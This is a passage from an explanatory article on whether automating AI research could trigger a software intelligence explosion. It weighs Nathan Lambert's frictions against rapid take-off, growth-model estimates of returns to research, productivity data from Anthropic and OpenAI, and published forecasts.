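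The dispute is largely about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. They already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and better methods might let them extrapolate further. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI could work around limits on computing and training time. However, while more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, it also lets companies train larger models, so the number of full-sized experiments they can run may not change. Epoch AI adds that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because new hardware made new software ideas possible.

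### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, language-model researcher Nathan Lambert argues that frictions, including three main ones, will prevent a rapid take-off. Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

The first is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single measure, such as the error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. During Lambert's doctorate, a field called AutoML was also supposed to automate model design, but it never changed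 researchers' jobs.

The second friction is that extra agents bring diminishing returns. Similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and someone has to direct the agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. In the growth model, this means a low λ. The third friction is that people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

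Expecting linear progress is more pessimistic on some measures than on others. If A grows linearly after full automation and λ = 1, r is only 0.5. But the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a roughly constant amount each time a model's effective compute doubles, so linear growth on that index means exponential growth in A, and r is 1.

Lambert had already rejected the best-known forecast of rapid acceleration, *AI 2027* by the AI Futures Project, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* in April 2025. In the forecast, AI first fully automates research engineering. People without AI help would then need only a moderate number of years to automate the rest of research, and AI engineers would shorten that time. Later systems develop better research judgement than any person, which is an important part of the forecast and is missing from Tadepalli's model. Such judgement would directly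 answer Lambert's first objection, and it would ease the computing bottleneck by getting more out of each experiment. The forecast's weak point is its assumption that AI will develop this judgement soon enough.

In reply to the second objection, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion *tokens*, or short pieces of text, a day. In one benchmark, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person up to a working day. If AI reached expert level using a similar number of tokens per task, OpenAI could run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Even with λ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in effort would make progress 32 times faster.

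This reply assumes that λ stays the same as the workforce grows, which Lambert doubts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour. A large one-off jump in speed could also happen with r below 1, but progress would then slow again.

### What the measurements reveal about r

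The published curves of self-improving agents are nearly useless for estimating r. Most show the percentage of tasks solved, which has to level off before 100 percent even if ability keeps growing. If the weights are fixed, a curve may also flatten because further changes to the scaffold no longer help. The imp@k results measure only one gain, and it takes at least two to see whether the gains are growing or shrinking.

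METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is more relevant, but it doesn't determine r either. Suppose AI does all the research, λ is 1 and r is 0.8, and a new tool doubles research effort once. The pace also doubles, but it then falls by 16 percent with each doubling of A, so after four doublings it is back at its old level. A lasting acceleration could be distinguished from this temporary one only if the pace kept rising while staff and computing stayed constant, and both have grown at Anthropic.

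Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that uses available data. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r is 1 before any computing bottleneck. In their model, progress then sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain per point was

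4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent.

Even 9 percent per point, which is probably too high, is below the threshold of 15 percent. Researchers would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach it. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably raise productivity more per point than the earlier ones did.

Better estimates would need data that only the companies have, especially how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than staff numbers, a given pace of progress implies a lower r. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give some teams more labour or computing. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they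 would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, estimated the chance that growth in effective computing (hardware combined with better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

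Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that once AI had automated AI research, software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They put the probability that it would then accelerate further at about 60 percent. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

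In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. His forecast is about automation and doesn't predict the value of r. Such a system could exist even if r were below 1, but each doubling of its software would then take longer than the last.
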